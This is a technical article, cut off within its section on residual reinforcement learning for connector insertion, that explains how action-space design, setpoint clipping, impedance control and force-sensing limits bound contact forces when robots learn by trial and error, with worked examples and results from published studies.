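# Action-space design and conservative actuation limits for safe robot learning

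## How a learned policy's output becomes motion and force

A robot that learns by trial and error improves a policy, a function (today usually a neural network) that maps observations such as camera images and joint angles to actions. Action-space design determines which actions the policy may output, how large they may be, and whether each number means a torque, a speed or a target position. Conservative actuation limits, applied between the network and the motors, further restrict force, speed, position or rate of change. Engineers use both because nobody checks a policy's commands before the robot carries them out. Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* that a robot acts almost at random for long stretches of the search, especially early in training.

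Suppose an untrained policy controls an arm whose gripper is just above a table. The arm's tip behaves like a 3 kg mass, and its software makes the tip act as if a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m connected it to a movable target point, called the setpoint. (The worked examples below reuse these two figures, which are illustrative and don't describe a particular product.) If the policy places the setpoint 10 cm below the tabletop, the table blocks the tip, the spring stays stretched by 10 cm, and the arm presses down with 100 N, about the weight of a 10 kg load. An untrained policy could just as easily place the setpoint 20 cm below the tabletop, which would produce 200 N. To keep the arm from pressing too hard, either the software and hardware beneath the policy must limit the force, or the policy's commands must be restricted.

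### Two loops at two speeds

Usually, a slow loop runs the policy, and a fast hand-written loop, the low-level controller, turns the policy's latest output into motor torques. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software suite for reinforcement learning on real arms, describes a policy at 10 Hz above a controller at 1,000 Hz, so each action governs 100 controller steps. *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used 20 Hz for the policy and 500 Hz for the controller. Aljalbout and colleagues used 60 Hz for the policy and, on the real robot, 1,000 Hz for the controller. *CRISP* (San José Pro, Hausdörfer and colleagues, 2025), an open-source set of such controllers, runs the fast loop at 1,000 Hz under two policies: an imitation-trained policy at about 30 Hz and a vision-language-action model (a large pretrained network that maps images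 and instructions to robot actions) at about 10 Hz. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* documents a link to the company's research arm that runs at the same 1,000 Hz and accepts joint torques, joint positions or velocities, and tip poses or velocities.

The difference in update rate matters most at contact. At 0.5 m/s, the tip travels 5 cm between two decisions of a 10 Hz policy and half a millimetre between two ticks of the fast loop. For up to a tenth of a second after a collision, the low-level controller therefore follows a command computed before the collision. This period is longer for the many recent policies that predict a short sequence of future actions, or action chunk, at once. *Plug, Play and Comply* (2026) uses the low-level controller to turn such sparse output into smooth motion while regulating contact. If a chunk contains ten setpoints, each 2 cm lower than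 the last, and the tip meets the table at the start, the example spring stretches to 20 cm and 200 N before the policy's next observation.

Between two policy outputs, the controller can hold the last one or interpolate to the next. Martín-Martín and colleagues interpolate linearly. On the example arm, a 5 cm jump of the setpoint would add 50 N at once. Spread over the 25 controller ticks between two of their policy's actions, the jump adds 2 N per tick, but the added force still reaches 50 N if the tip cannot move.

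### The control laws

Here $q$ is the vector of joint positions, $\dot q$ the joint velocities, $\tau$ the joint torques and $a$ the policy's action. A subscript $d$ marks a desired value. The control laws below omit the terms that cancel gravity, which the controller or the robot's firmware adds separately.

With joint torque as the action space there is hardly a law at all:

$$\tau = a$$

A policy that outputs torque must learn everything that a feedback controller would otherwise supply. Aljalbout and colleagues trained such policies in simulation to push a box across a table, but never obtained one that was safe to run on the real arm. The policies stayed jerky or aggressive even with extra penalties and a higher control frequency. Martín-Martín and colleagues, however, call torque the safer command for contact, since the specified torque limits the force on the environment. They can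 both be right, because a modest torque pushes only modestly against a table but keeps accelerating the arm in free air.

For joint velocity, Martín-Martín and colleagues use

$$\tau = k_v(\dot q_d - \dot q)$$

where $k_v$ is a gain, the torque per unit of velocity error. If the table stalls the joint, $\dot q$ is zero and the torque stays at $k_v \dot q_d$ for as long as the command lasts. Aljalbout and colleagues also offer the policy joint velocities, but their controller adds the commanded velocity up over time into a desired position and applies

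$$\tau = K(q_d - q) + D(\dot q_d - \dot q)$$

with stiffness $K$ and damping $D$. Here a stalled joint meets a growing torque, because $q_d$ keeps moving while $q$ does not. Translated to the tip of the example arm, a command of 0.1 m/s into the table yields 100 N from the spring after one second and 200 N after two. So "joint velocity control" can mean a constant push or a mounting one, and the name of the action space does not settle which.

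With joint position as the action, the common law is a spring and a brake at every joint:

$$\tau = K_p(q_d - q) - K_v\dot q$$

$K_p$ is torque per radian of error, and $K_v$ is torque per radian per second. The desired velocity is usually left out, as learnsyslab's *getting started controller details* explains for the CRISP controllers, so the second term only slows the motion down. A drawback is that the tip's stiffness varies with posture. A single joint with a stiffness of 250 Nm/rad gives the example arm's 1,000 N/m over a 0.5 m lever, but only about 510 N/m over 0.7 m.

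Impedance control at the end effector removes that dependence by defining the spring where the contact happens. Let $x$ be the measured pose of the tip and $x_d$ the setpoint. The controller computes a force and converts it to torques:

$$F = K(x_d - x) - D\dot x, \qquad \tau = J^\top F$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix that turns joint velocities into tip velocity ($\dot x = J\dot q$), and its transpose turns a force at the tip into joint torques. $K$ is now in newtons per metre and $D$ in newton-seconds per metre, and orientation has its own matching term. When the tip is still against something, the damping term is zero and the contact force equals stiffness times offset. Most of the force figures above come from this product.

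San José Pro and colleagues also provide a variant that multiplies the bracket by the arm's effective mass at the tip, $\Lambda$:

$$\tau = J^\top \Lambda\,[K(x_d - x) - D\dot x]$$

Operational-space control that scales force by the arm's effective mass has been described as more precise but less compliant in contact. Its gains are accelerations per metre of error, so they cannot be compared directly with stiffnesses in N/m. An example configuration from the simulation framework robosuite sets the gain to 150. This is equivalent to a stiffness of 450 N/m when the effective mass at the tip is 3 kg, and 900 N/m in a posture where the effective mass is twice that.

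Martín-Martín and colleagues let the policy choose the gains as well as the pose, so that the arm can be stiff along one axis and soft along another. The cap on force then depends on the highest stiffness the policy can choose. The matching controller in BEHAVIOR's *osc controller*, also simulation software, limits the gain to between 10 and 300 by default, which would be 30 to 900 N/m on the example arm.

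### Absolute and relative actions

A position command can name a place or a displacement. ManiSkill's *Controllers / Action Spaces*, the manual of another simulator, sets the options out as separate controllers, which in the notation used here read:

- absolute: $x_d(t) = a(t)$
- relative to the measured pose: $x_d(t) = x(t) + a(t)$
- relative to the previous setpoint: $x_d(t) = x_d(t-1) + a(t)$

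The last two behave almost identically in free space with good tracking, but very differently against a table. The robosuite example scales each translation action to at most 5 cm. If the controller adds that to the measured pose, the setpoint is never more than 5 cm from a blocked tip, and the example arm presses with at most 50 N however long the policy keeps commanding downward motion. If the controller adds it to the previous setpoint, ten full downward actions put the setpoint half a metre into the table, for a nominal force of 500 N. Noise alone is enough to cause trouble in the second case, because uniform random actions of up to 5 cm make the setpoint wander, with a typical spread of 29 cm after 100 steps, or ten seconds at 10 Hz.

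Adding to the measured pose has drawbacks too. Each update starts from wherever the arm is, so the setpoint can jump from 5 cm below a stationary tip to 5 cm above it in one step. Adding to the previous setpoint limits the jump to 5 cm. Aljalbout and colleagues measured how often commands broke the robot's motion constraints, such as those on acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). For joint-position actions in the pushing task, the share was 98% when the controller added to the measured state and 3% when it added to the previous setpoint. Absolute joint positions broke a constraint every time. For tip positions in the same task, the order reversed, with 35% for the measured state and 99% for the previous setpoint, so adding to the previous setpoint does not always give smoother motion. It also left a larger gap between setpoint and arm, as expected from the arithmetic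 of the half-metre setpoint.

A relative action also differs from the displacement it produces. With damping of 110 N per m/s, just enough to prevent overshoot, the example arm covers only about 2.7 cm of a commanded 5 cm in the 100 ms before the next action. *SPACE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that this shortfall is common across robots, so the command has to exceed the desired motion. To move the example tip 5 cm in 100 ms from rest, a policy must learn to command about 9 cm. If an obstacle blocks the tip, the arm then presses on it with 92 N, rather than the 50 N expected from the intended 5 cm. The shortfall also varies between individual machines. When Lee and colleagues replayed one arm's recorded commands on a second unit of the same model, the position error rose from 6.3 mm to 32.6 mm. A limit set in command units is therefore not the same physical limit on every arm.

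Most designers choose between these options based on performance, not force. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 13,000 trials on real robots. Relative actions consistently did better. For one family of policies commanding the tip of a single arm, they raised the average progress score from 69.0 to 89.6. In action chunks, measuring each displacement from the robot's state at the start of the chunk worked better than measuring it from the preceding predicted step, because errors accumulate from step to step in the second method (by a factor of up to about 13 over 20 steps). The policies learned from human demonstrations, not by trial and error, and the scores don't measure contact force.

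### What each limit bounds

Engineers add limits on top of the control law, each on one physical quantity. Clipping replaces a command outside its bounds with the nearest value inside them. The last column shows each limit applied to the example arm.

| Limit | Bounds | Leaves free | Example arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip on torque | Static push | Speed in free space, hence energy at impact | With a clip worth 30 N at the tip, 30 cm of undamped travel gives 2.4 m/s and 9 J |
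| Clip on velocity | Speed in free space | Push on an obstacle, where the controller adds velocity up into a setpoint | 0.25 m/s means 0.09 J of motion, but 250 N after one second against the table |
| Clip on relative position action | Spring stretch, if added to the measured pose; setpoint speed, if added to the previous setpoint | Momentum in the first case, accumulated stretch in the second | 5 cm gives 50 N in total, or 50 N more with every step |
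| Rate limit | Change of a command per step | The value it finally reaches | At 1 cm per step and 10 Hz, 100 N after one second |
| Workspace box on the setpoint | Where the tip can come to rest | Speed and force inside the box | A floor at table height prevents a steady push on the table, yet allows 100 N on a carton 10 cm tall |
| Smoothing | Sudden acceleration and jerk | The eventual setpoint; it also adds delay | A setpoint 10 cm into the table still ends at 100 N |
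| Force-triggered stop | How long a force stays above the threshold | The first peak of an impact, and all force below the threshold | A steady 39 N never trips a 40 N stop |

The torque and velocity rows mirror each other because all of the torque goes into pushing when the tip is stationary against a tabletop, and into acceleration when the arm moves freely in the air. With both clips in place, the example arm can deliver 30 N at rest and about 0.1 J in motion, which makes it much gentler than with either clip alone.

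The limits on real arms are generous by comparison. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives the Franka Research 3 torque limits of 87 Nm on each of the first four joints and 12 Nm on each of the last three. A joint at 87 Nm pushing over a half-metre lever exerts 174 N. Torque may change by 1,000 Nm per second, so a joint can go from zero to 87 Nm in 87 ms, within a single step of a 10 Hz policy. The tip may move at up to 3 m/s, and a 3 kg mass at that speed has 13.5 J of kinetic energy. A command that breaks a necessary condition aborts the motion, but the conditions depend on the control mode. The 3 m/s limit applies to tip-pose and tip-velocity commands. For torque commands, which an impedance controller typically uses, the only necessary condition on the page is the torque-rate limit.

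It also matters where in the chain a limit is applied. BEHAVIOR's controller clips and scales the policy's command, computes the joint efforts from it, and then clips those to the motor limits. The first clip restricts what the policy can command, and the final one keeps the efforts within the motor limits even if the control law in between has a bad gain. The control chain described in learnsyslab's documentation also ends with a clamp on torque and torque rate. San José Pro and colleagues also filter the targets and clip the tracking error, which in effect keeps the setpoint within a fixed distance of the measured pose. Franka's own driver, according to its ROS documentation, applies rate limiting by default in at least one control function and lets users set torque thresholds for collision detection.

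Which of these limits is conservative enough depends on what could be damaged. The manufacturer's limits mostly protect the robot itself from excess torque, jerk and hitting its own joint stops. The objects it handles can be far more delicate. Luo and colleagues, whose robot inserted components into circuit boards, warn that an overly stiff controller can bend the pins, and they put the tolerable offset between arm and setpoint for such parts on the order of micrometres. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, an offset of 100 micrometres produces 0.1 N, less than a thousandth of the force one Franka joint can exert half a metre from its axis.

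Contact with people raises further problems, because people move and a hand trapped against a table cannot recoil. Luo and colleagues require their controller to avoid damaging the robot or the objects around it, but set no requirement for people. Martín-Martín and colleagues penalised forces above 40 N, the robot's payload, during training and stopped the real robot whenever it exceeded that payload. In one of ten whiteboard-wiping trials, the robot moved abruptly and triggered the stop. The 40 N threshold was sensible for the arm, but it does not indicate how much force a finger can safely withstand.

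Engineers disagree about where to restrict a learned policy's actions. Some put a compliant controller under the policy and keep the setpoint close to the measured pose, so that the controller acts like a soft spring and limits the force. Others let the policy learn only a small, bounded correction to a controller they already trust. Others want limits that come with a proof, such as an energy tank, a software energy budget that the controller must draw on before it can push. Critics of these approaches think the policy should keep broad authority over force and motion, because tight limits can rule out actions a task needs. Still others don't trust limits inside the learning software, so they enforce them in separate layers, down to the robot's own safety hardware. They disagree about whether such limits reduce harm in practice, how much they impede learning, whether a policy can still produce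 large forces while obeying all of them, and which hazards cannot be prevented by limiting commands.

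## The case for a compliant controller with bounded setpoints

An arm that explores at random will run into tables, fixtures and workpieces. Supporters of a compliant controller with bounded setpoints accept those collisions and try to make them harmless. If the contact force stays below what would damage the robot or the workpiece, nobody has to predict which actions an untrained policy will try.

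The compliant half of this design dates from 1985, when Hogan argued in *Impedance Control* that a robot handling an object is mechanically coupled to it, so an engineer cannot treat the arm as an isolated system. In his view, controlling position or force alone is inadequate, and the controller must also govern how the arm responds dynamically when something pushes on it.

An untrained policy constantly misjudges the height of surfaces and pushes where there is no surface. If the table is 1 mm higher than expected, a rigid position controller with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m presses on it with 100 N, while the example arm's compliant controller, at 1,000 N/m, presses with 1 N. If the table is missing, a pure force controller set to 10 N accelerates the 3 kg tip at 3.3 m/s², while the compliant controller brings the arm to rest at the setpoint.

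### Letting the policy choose the stiffness

Martín-Martín and colleagues let the policy choose its own gains in an action space they called VICES (variable impedance control in end-effector space). The policy outputs a change of pose, plus stiffness and damping for each of six axes, three of translation and three of rotation. On a simulated Franka Panda arm, they compared VICES with control of joint torques, velocities and positions, with variable stiffness at the joints, and with fixed low, medium and high stiffness at the end effector. They ran training five times for each action space, using different random seeds.

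There were three tasks. In path following, the tip had to pass within 5 cm of four points in the air. In door opening, the closed gripper caged a handle and had to bring the door to 60 degrees. In wiping, the arm had to rub a stain off a table at an unknown location, with friction that varied tenfold between runs. The policy's only view of the scene in the wiping task was a 48-by-48-pixel image.

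Letting the policy choose its stiffness brought no advantage on the door task. A policy with a fixed medium stiffness learned faster than VICES, and both ended near 100% success. A fixed high stiffness also opened the door but used more force, and a fixed low stiffness could not overcome the friction. On the wiping task, VICES learned fastest and earned the highest reward, with a mean force of 28 N against the robot's payload of 40 N. Policies using the other action spaces either pressed harder on average or pressed too lightly to wipe.

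Training penalized forces above the payload in every action space, so the ranking is fair evidence that adjustable stiffness makes a gentle solution easier to find. However, the 28 N mean reflects the penalty as well as the action space, and it can hide short peaks in force.

Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti (2019), in *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks*, came closer to separating the two influences. They trained a simulated one-legged hopper, 32 cm tall, on ground whose height changed by up to 5 cm in either direction without warning. When the reward depended only on how high the hopper's body rose, the policies landed with excessive impacts regardless of the controller, so the team added a penalty on large forces. With that penalty, policies that commanded torque failed completely. Across 100 training runs each, policies that set their own joint stiffness succeeded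 more often than those with the best fixed stiffness, and the best of them scored higher than any fixed-stiffness policy. Compliance therefore made gentle landings learnable, but only when the reward also penalized large forces.

The same experiments exposed a second gap. A policy that controls both stiffness and target can set the target far from the joint's current position and lower the stiffness to match, which produces the same torque as a near target with high stiffness. Bogdanovic and colleagues discouraged this with another penalty, on the distance between the desired position and the position actually reached one step later. Such a penalty shapes what the policy eventually learns, but it does not stop an untrained policy from setting a distant target.

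The hardware trials of VICES don't test exploration either. Martín-Martín and colleagues trained wiping policies entirely in simulation and ran the best one on the real arm without retraining or force sensing. It wiped the board in 8 of 10 trials. In one failure it left part of the mark, and in the other it moved abruptly and triggered the safety stop. If a trained policy can still do that, one that is still learning is a greater worry, particularly since changing the stiffness during motion can itself make an arm unstable.

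More recent work limits this authority. In *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026), the policy still chooses the gains, but an execution layer forces them into a permitted set, limits their rate of change to 2,800 controller units per second and keeps a fixed guard at 75 N. The policy also receives the force limit as an input. Because the execution layer keeps the gains in the permitted set, the evaluation measures the policy and controller together, and staying within the set can't be attributed to the policy alone.

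### How many steps learning takes

Compliance could also reduce harm indirectly if it helps a policy learn in fewer steps, because the robot would spend less time exploring and hit fewer things. *A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks* (Varin, Grossman and Kuindersma, 2019) measured learning speed on a simulated seven-joint Kuka arm with three tasks: driving a nail that resists 20 N, inserting a peg with 2 mm of clearance, and pushing a narrow upright block without toppling it. It used two common learning algorithms, PPO, which learns only from the current policy's own trials, and SAC, which reuses stored ones. The table gives the thousands of steps needed to reach an 80% success criterion with each action space. "Inverse dynamics" means a controller that uses a model of the arm's masses to compute the torques for a desired acceleration.

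| Task and algorithm | Impedance at the tip | Inverse dynamics at the joints | Spring and damper at the joints | Torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammering, PPO | 110 | 280 | 400 | 450 |
| Insertion, PPO | 140 | 470 | 610 | 460 |
| Pushing, PPO | 210 | 300 | 230 | 590 |
| Hammering, SAC | 12 | 29 | 77 | 145 |
| Insertion, SAC | 390 | 470 | 940 | 940 |
| Pushing, SAC | 180 | 240 | 900 | Not within 5,000 |

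Impedance control was fastest in all six comparisons, and 2.4 to 12 times faster than torque control where torque control succeeded. The policies acted at 10 Hz, so if each step is one decision, hammering with SAC took 20 minutes of robot time with impedance control and four hours with torque control, while pushing with PPO took just under six hours with impedance control and more than 16 with torque control.

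Varin and colleagues strengthened the torque baseline by switching gravity off or compensating for it, and by scaling the torque at each joint to the mass it has to move. The torque policies learned none of the tasks without this help, and even with it they moved more aggressively, with collisions that looked uncontrolled. This observation is qualitative, and the study reports no contact forces.

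Compliance explains only part of the advantage. The impedance policies command the position of the tip, where the rewards are also defined, whereas a policy that commands joints must first learn which joint angles put the peg over the hole. Varin and colleagues offer this as a main reason for the faster learning. They stress compliance most for the pushing task, because a hard touch topples the block and spoils the rest of the episode. On that task, the joint-level spring and damper nearly matched impedance control under PPO but fell far behind under SAC, so the size of the benefit also depends on the algorithm.

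### Clipping the setpoint

Lowering the stiffness reduces the force from a distant setpoint but makes the arm less accurate. In SERL, Luo and colleagues therefore limit how far the spring can stretch. Their control law is

$$F = k_p\,e + k_d\,\dot e + F_{ff} + F_{cor}$$

where $e$ is the gap $x_d - x$, $k_p$ and $k_d$ are the stiffness and damping, $F_{ff}$ is an optional feedforward force (one added regardless of the gap) and $F_{cor}$ compensates for Coriolis effects. At every tick of the fast loop, the controller checks whether $e$ exceeds a chosen distance $\Delta$. If it does, the controller replaces the setpoint with the point at distance $\Delta$ from the arm in the same direction. The policy may ask for a point 20 cm inside the table, and the spring still stretches by no more than $\Delta$.

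The bound on the spring term follows directly, as $k_p\Delta$. The damping term needs one more step. Since $e$ always lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$, it can change by at most $2\Delta$ from one tick to the next. With $f$ ticks per second its rate of change is at most $2\Delta f$, so the spring and damper together satisfy

$$|F| \le k_p\,\Delta + 2\,k_d\,\Delta\,f$$

On the example arm, with $\Delta$ = 5 mm, $k_p$ = 1,000 N/m, $k_d$ = 110 N·s/m and $f$ = 1,000 Hz, the first term is 5 N and the second is 1,100 N. So the formula guarantees only that the force stays below about 1,100 N, which is far too high for a conservative limit.

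The 1,100 N peak would occur only if the gap swung from 5 mm on one side of the tip to 5 mm on the other within a millisecond, a relative speed of 10 m/s. The Franka arm's tip is limited to 3 m/s, so the setpoint would have to jump, but Luo and colleagues smooth the policy's target before they clip it. The peak would also last only one millisecond tick, giving an impulse of 1.1 N·s, enough to change the speed of a 3 kg mass by 0.37 m/s. A Franka joint couldn't produce the peak anyway, because its torque can change by at most 1,000 Nm per second, which is 1 Nm per tick, or 2 N at half a metre from the axis.

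In a more ordinary case, a 5 cm action is spread evenly over 100 ms while the table blocks the tip. The setpoint moves at 0.5 m/s and reaches the clip after 10 ms. Damping adds 55 N during those 10 ms, then nothing once the gap is constant, and the push stays at 5 N. Controllers that apply damping to the tip's own velocity, like the impedance law given earlier, avoid the 55 N because their damping only slows the tip. The sustained push is 5 N in both versions. Neither version covers the impact of a tip that arrives at speed, because the energy of that impact is already in the moving arm.

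### Why the clip sits in the fast loop

Luo and colleagues rejected the simpler option of clipping the policy's output and leaving the controller unchanged, because it would make learning harder. A policy restricted to the micrometre offsets that circuit-board pins tolerate would need an enormous number of steps to move a useful distance. For the follow-up system, HIL-SERL, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained an arm to insert memory cards in episodes of at most 100 steps, from starting points spread over 4 cm. With steps of 100 micrometres, the arm could move at most 1 cm in an episode.

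Clipping in the fast loop avoids the problem because the measured pose moves. In free space the arm follows the setpoint, the next tick measures the new pose, and the allowed region moves along with the arm. Against a table the pose stays where it is, and so does the region. Let $M$ be the number of controller ticks per action. The setpoint can then advance by up to $M\Delta$ during one action, and the clip leaves free motion alone as long as

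$$M\,\Delta \ge |a|_{max}$$

where $|a|_{max}$ is the largest displacement the policy can command. With SERL's 100 ticks per action, a $\Delta$ of 5 mm allows actions of up to 50 cm, and even 100 micrometres allows 1 cm.

This condition assumes that the arm keeps up with the setpoint, which takes force. The clipped spring can pull the example arm with at most 5 N, which accelerates 3 kg at 1.7 m/s² and moves it only about 8 mm in the first 100 ms, even without damping. To cover 5 cm in that time from rest, the arm needs 30 N and therefore a $\Delta$ of 30 mm, which also raises the steady force on an obstacle to 30 N. $\Delta$ limits both forces because the same spring accelerates the arm in air and presses it against the obstacle. However, Luo and colleagues show a log in which their clip does not alter a fast movement through free space, which suggests that their bound was looser, relative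 to the arm's mass, than the 5 mm used here.

HIL-SERL supports this with its two most dynamic tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan. For these, Luo and colleagues removed the controller's spring. The policy directly commanded forces and a torque at the tip at 10 Hz, and the controller converted them to joint torques, so there was no setpoint to clip.

### Force sensors as the alternative

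Luo and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on force measurements to limit contact force. First, force-torque sensors can be noisy, and suitable hardware and calibration are hard to get. Second, even with a good threshold, it isn't clear how the robot should move to stay below it while allowing the policy to learn. Their policies still receive measured force and torque among their inputs, but the safety limit doesn't depend on those measurements.

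Dawson, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Barrier functions enable safety-conscious force-feedback control*, built the kind of controller that Luo and colleagues decided against. The user states the largest acceptable force on each axis, and the controller enforces it through a control barrier function, a measure of how close the system is to an unsafe state. For a measured force $w$ and a limit $w_{max}$ on one axis, they use

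$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w^2 - w_{max}^2\right)$$

which is negative while the force is acceptable. The controller may only choose motions for which $\dot h \le -\alpha h$, with $\alpha$ a positive constant. To turn this into a speed limit, they treat the contact as a linear spring of stiffness $k$, so that moving further into it at speed $v$ raises the force at the rate $kv$. The condition becomes

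$$w\,k\,v \le \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(w_{max}^2 - w^2\right)$$

The arm may press forward quickly while the force is well below the limit. The permitted speed falls as the force grows and reaches zero at the limit, above which the arm has to retreat. The table's stiffness $k$ doesn't need to be measured, because an unknown $k$ only rescales $\alpha$.

Dawson and colleagues tested it on a TIAGo mobile robot with a limit of 25 N. The arm held its pose with a 20 N bag hanging from it and lowered the bag when another 5 N was added. With $\Delta$ at 25 mm, the example arm's clipped spring would also give way at 25 N, but it would already sag by 20 mm under the first 20 N. The stiffness controller they used for comparison couldn't hold the 20 N bag. Measurement noise and a slow control loop had kept them from raising its stiffness above 40 N/m, a twenty-fifth of the example arm's, so the result is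 weak evidence of how a spring would perform in a 1,000 Hz torque loop.

The sensor published its measurements at 30 Hz. In the 33 ms between readings, a tip moving at 0.5 m/s travels 1.7 cm, which adds 17 N at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m before the controller can respond. The setpoint clip acts every millisecond. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that people carrying panels with the robot sometimes found it sluggish because of the limited bandwidth, and they expect better hardware to reduce the problem. A more important limitation here is that the study involved no learned policy, so the second objection from Luo and colleagues remains open. The sensor does register force from every cause, including impact and a person's push, whereas the clip relies on a force estimate calculated from distance and stiffness.

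*SHaRe-RL* (2025), a method for industrial assembly, combines compliant control with measured force. Its limit on the commanded force along each axis is

$$F_{lim} = \alpha(|F_{meas}|)\,F_{max}$$

where $\alpha$ is now a function that equals 1 when the sensor measures no contact and falls as the measured force rises. The arm has the full $F_{max}$ for accelerating through free space and much less once it touches something, which is the separation that a fixed $\Delta$ can't provide. Part of the motive is learning speed, because violent contacts end episodes early and skew the data the policy learns from.

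The limit's behavior at contact depends on the shape of $\alpha$. Suppose that $F_{max}$ is 60 N and $\alpha = 1/(1 + F/10)$, where $F$ is the measured force in newtons. Suppose also, as *SHaRe-RL* does, that each measured force equals the force commanded one step before. A policy that always demands the maximum then applies 60 N at first touch, 9 N at the next step, then 32 N and 14 N, and settles at 20 N. The steady force is a third of the free-space limit, but the first touch is at full force because the limit shrinks only after the sensor registers contact.

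### What the real-robot results support

The strongest argument for clipped setpoints is that robots have learned delicate tasks with them. With SERL's controller and 20 demonstrations per task, a Franka arm learned to insert circuit-board components in 20 minutes and to route a cable in 31, then succeeded in 100 of 100 trials on each task. A University of Washington team set up the software on its own robot and got the same score on a peg-insertion task after 19 minutes of training. HIL-SERL later trained robots on tasks involving memory cards, furniture panels, a car dashboard and a timing belt, with 100% success on every task. Training mostly took 1 to 2.5 hours, but the timing belt took six.

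There is much less evidence on damage. Luo and colleagues report that the computer booted after the robot had assembled its motherboard, and they cite this as a sign that training had not harmed the delicate components, but they give no peak forces or count of broken parts. The SERL paper includes controller logs for one axis, which confirm that the clip holds back the target as designed when the arm meets a hard surface. Luo and colleagues also call the clipping crucial for learning contact tasks, but they report no run with only the clip removed. The success rates are for the whole system, which includes demonstrations and a learning algorithm chosen for its efficiency.

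The exploration in HIL-SERL was not very random either. A person watched the robot and took over with a 3D mouse when the policy headed for an undesirable or unrecoverable state, often at first and less as the policy improved. On the three tasks where Luo and colleagues removed both the demonstrations and the corrections, success fell to 0%. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it was 48% for the memory card, 0% for the dashboard and 100% for the pan. A supervisor who keeps the arm near sensible trajectories also prevents collisions, which partly explains why the motherboard was not damaged.

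Engineers still use the design. The CRISP controllers from 2025 clip the tracking error, and *PAKT* (2026), which presents a method for teaching the arm by guiding it by hand, used HIL-SERL with clipping as its baseline. The clipping in that baseline is asymmetric, so the bound can be tighter in one direction than in the other. On the example arm, allowing an error of 2 mm towards the table and 10 mm away from it would limit the force in those directions to 2 N and 10 N.

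*PAKT*'s own method omits the clip. It keeps the baseline's stiffness, computes the damping from stiffness and inertia, and passes the 10 Hz actions through a reference generator with a time constant of about 33 ms and limits on velocity and acceleration. Because several things change at once, the comparison with HIL-SERL can't isolate the effect of clipping. The two designs also bound different quantities. Limits on velocity and acceleration control how quickly the spring stretches against a table. How far it finally stretches depends on whether successive setpoints can accumulate.

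## The case for learning only a bounded correction to a trusted controller

A clipped setpoint limits how hard an arm can push, but the policy still has to discover the whole task by trial and error. Supporters of residual reinforcement learning think that most of this exploration is unnecessary. Engineers often have a controller that already takes the arm to roughly the right place and fails only over the last few millimetres, where friction, misalignment and contact matter. They keep that controller and let learning add a small correction:

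$$u = \pi_{base}(s) + \alpha\,\pi_{res}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, $u$ is the command, and $\pi_{base}$ is the existing controller, or base. Each output of the residual policy $\pi_{res}$ lies between -1 and 1, so $\alpha$ is the largest correction it can make on any axis in one step. However badly an untrained residual policy behaves, each command stays within $\alpha$, on each axis, of the command the trusted controller would have given.

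Two groups proposed the idea independently in 2018. Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, had a Sawyer arm lower a block into the gap between two standing blocks without tipping them over. When the standing blocks were straight, the hand-written controller succeeded in 20 of 20 trials both with and without a learned correction. When the team randomly tilted the blocks by 20 degrees either way, the controller alone succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and the corrected version succeeded in 15 after about three hours of training on the real robot. The residual policy had learned to nudge the blocks into place, which is hard to program by hand. The arm also ran on a compliant impedance controller, so the correction was not its only protection.

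*Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) tested learned corrections to a base controller on six simulated tasks, with five training runs each. On five tasks, the base controller succeeded only 15% to 55% of the time because of sensor noise, slippery objects, badly tuned gains or a crude planner. With the corrections, success rates reached 100% on three tasks and about 80% on two that required dragging an object with a hook. Learning from scratch failed on both hook tasks.

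To avoid making a good base controller worse, Silver and colleagues set the last layer of the residual network to zero, so that it initially made no correction. They also trained the critic, the network that estimates how much reward an action will bring, for a while before letting the residual policy change. Success still dipped early in training before recovering. Starting from zero protects the base controller only until the first updates, after which a poorly trained critic can push the correction in the wrong direction.

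Neither group's formula multiplies the learned output by a small $\alpha$. Silver and colleagues describe a poor base controller as a source of "hints" that the learned policy may override. The original experiments therefore show that a base controller makes learning easier, but they don't test how well a tight bound protects the robot.

### Plugging in connectors

Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, applied the method to three electrical connectors: a USB plug, a D-Sub plug with several pins, and a tight waterproof plug called Model-E. Their base is a proportional controller, which commands a movement towards the goal in proportion to the remaining distance:

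$$\pi_{base}(s) = -k\,(x - x^*)$$

$x$ is the position of the tip and $x^*$ is the goal. The gain $k$ is 1 along both horizontal axes and 0.3 along the vertical, so the arm centres the plug over the socket before descending far.

The table shows success rates over 25 runs per method, first with the exact goal position and then with a 1 mm error in that position. The learned policies received only a 32-by-32-pixel image, and their reward measured how closely that image matched one of the finished task. SAC is the algorithm mentioned earlier that reuses stored trials. TD3 is a related algorithm whose policy always gives the same output for the same input, apart from noise added during training.

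| Connector | Base alone | Base and SAC correction | Base and TD3 correction | SAC without a base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB | 100% / 60% | 100% / 80% | 0% / 0% | 36% / 32% |
| D-Sub | 100% / 44% | 100% / 64% | 52% / 52% | 0% / 0% |
| Model-E | 52% / 24% | 100% / 76% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

(For Model-E with the 1 mm error, the paper's text gives 16 successes in 25 runs, or 64%, instead of 76%.)

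With SAC, the correction helped most where the base controller was weakest. Policies without a base controller sometimes learned to make the image look more like the goal by lowering the plug in front of or behind the socket instead of inserting it. The base controller's horizontal pull prevented this.

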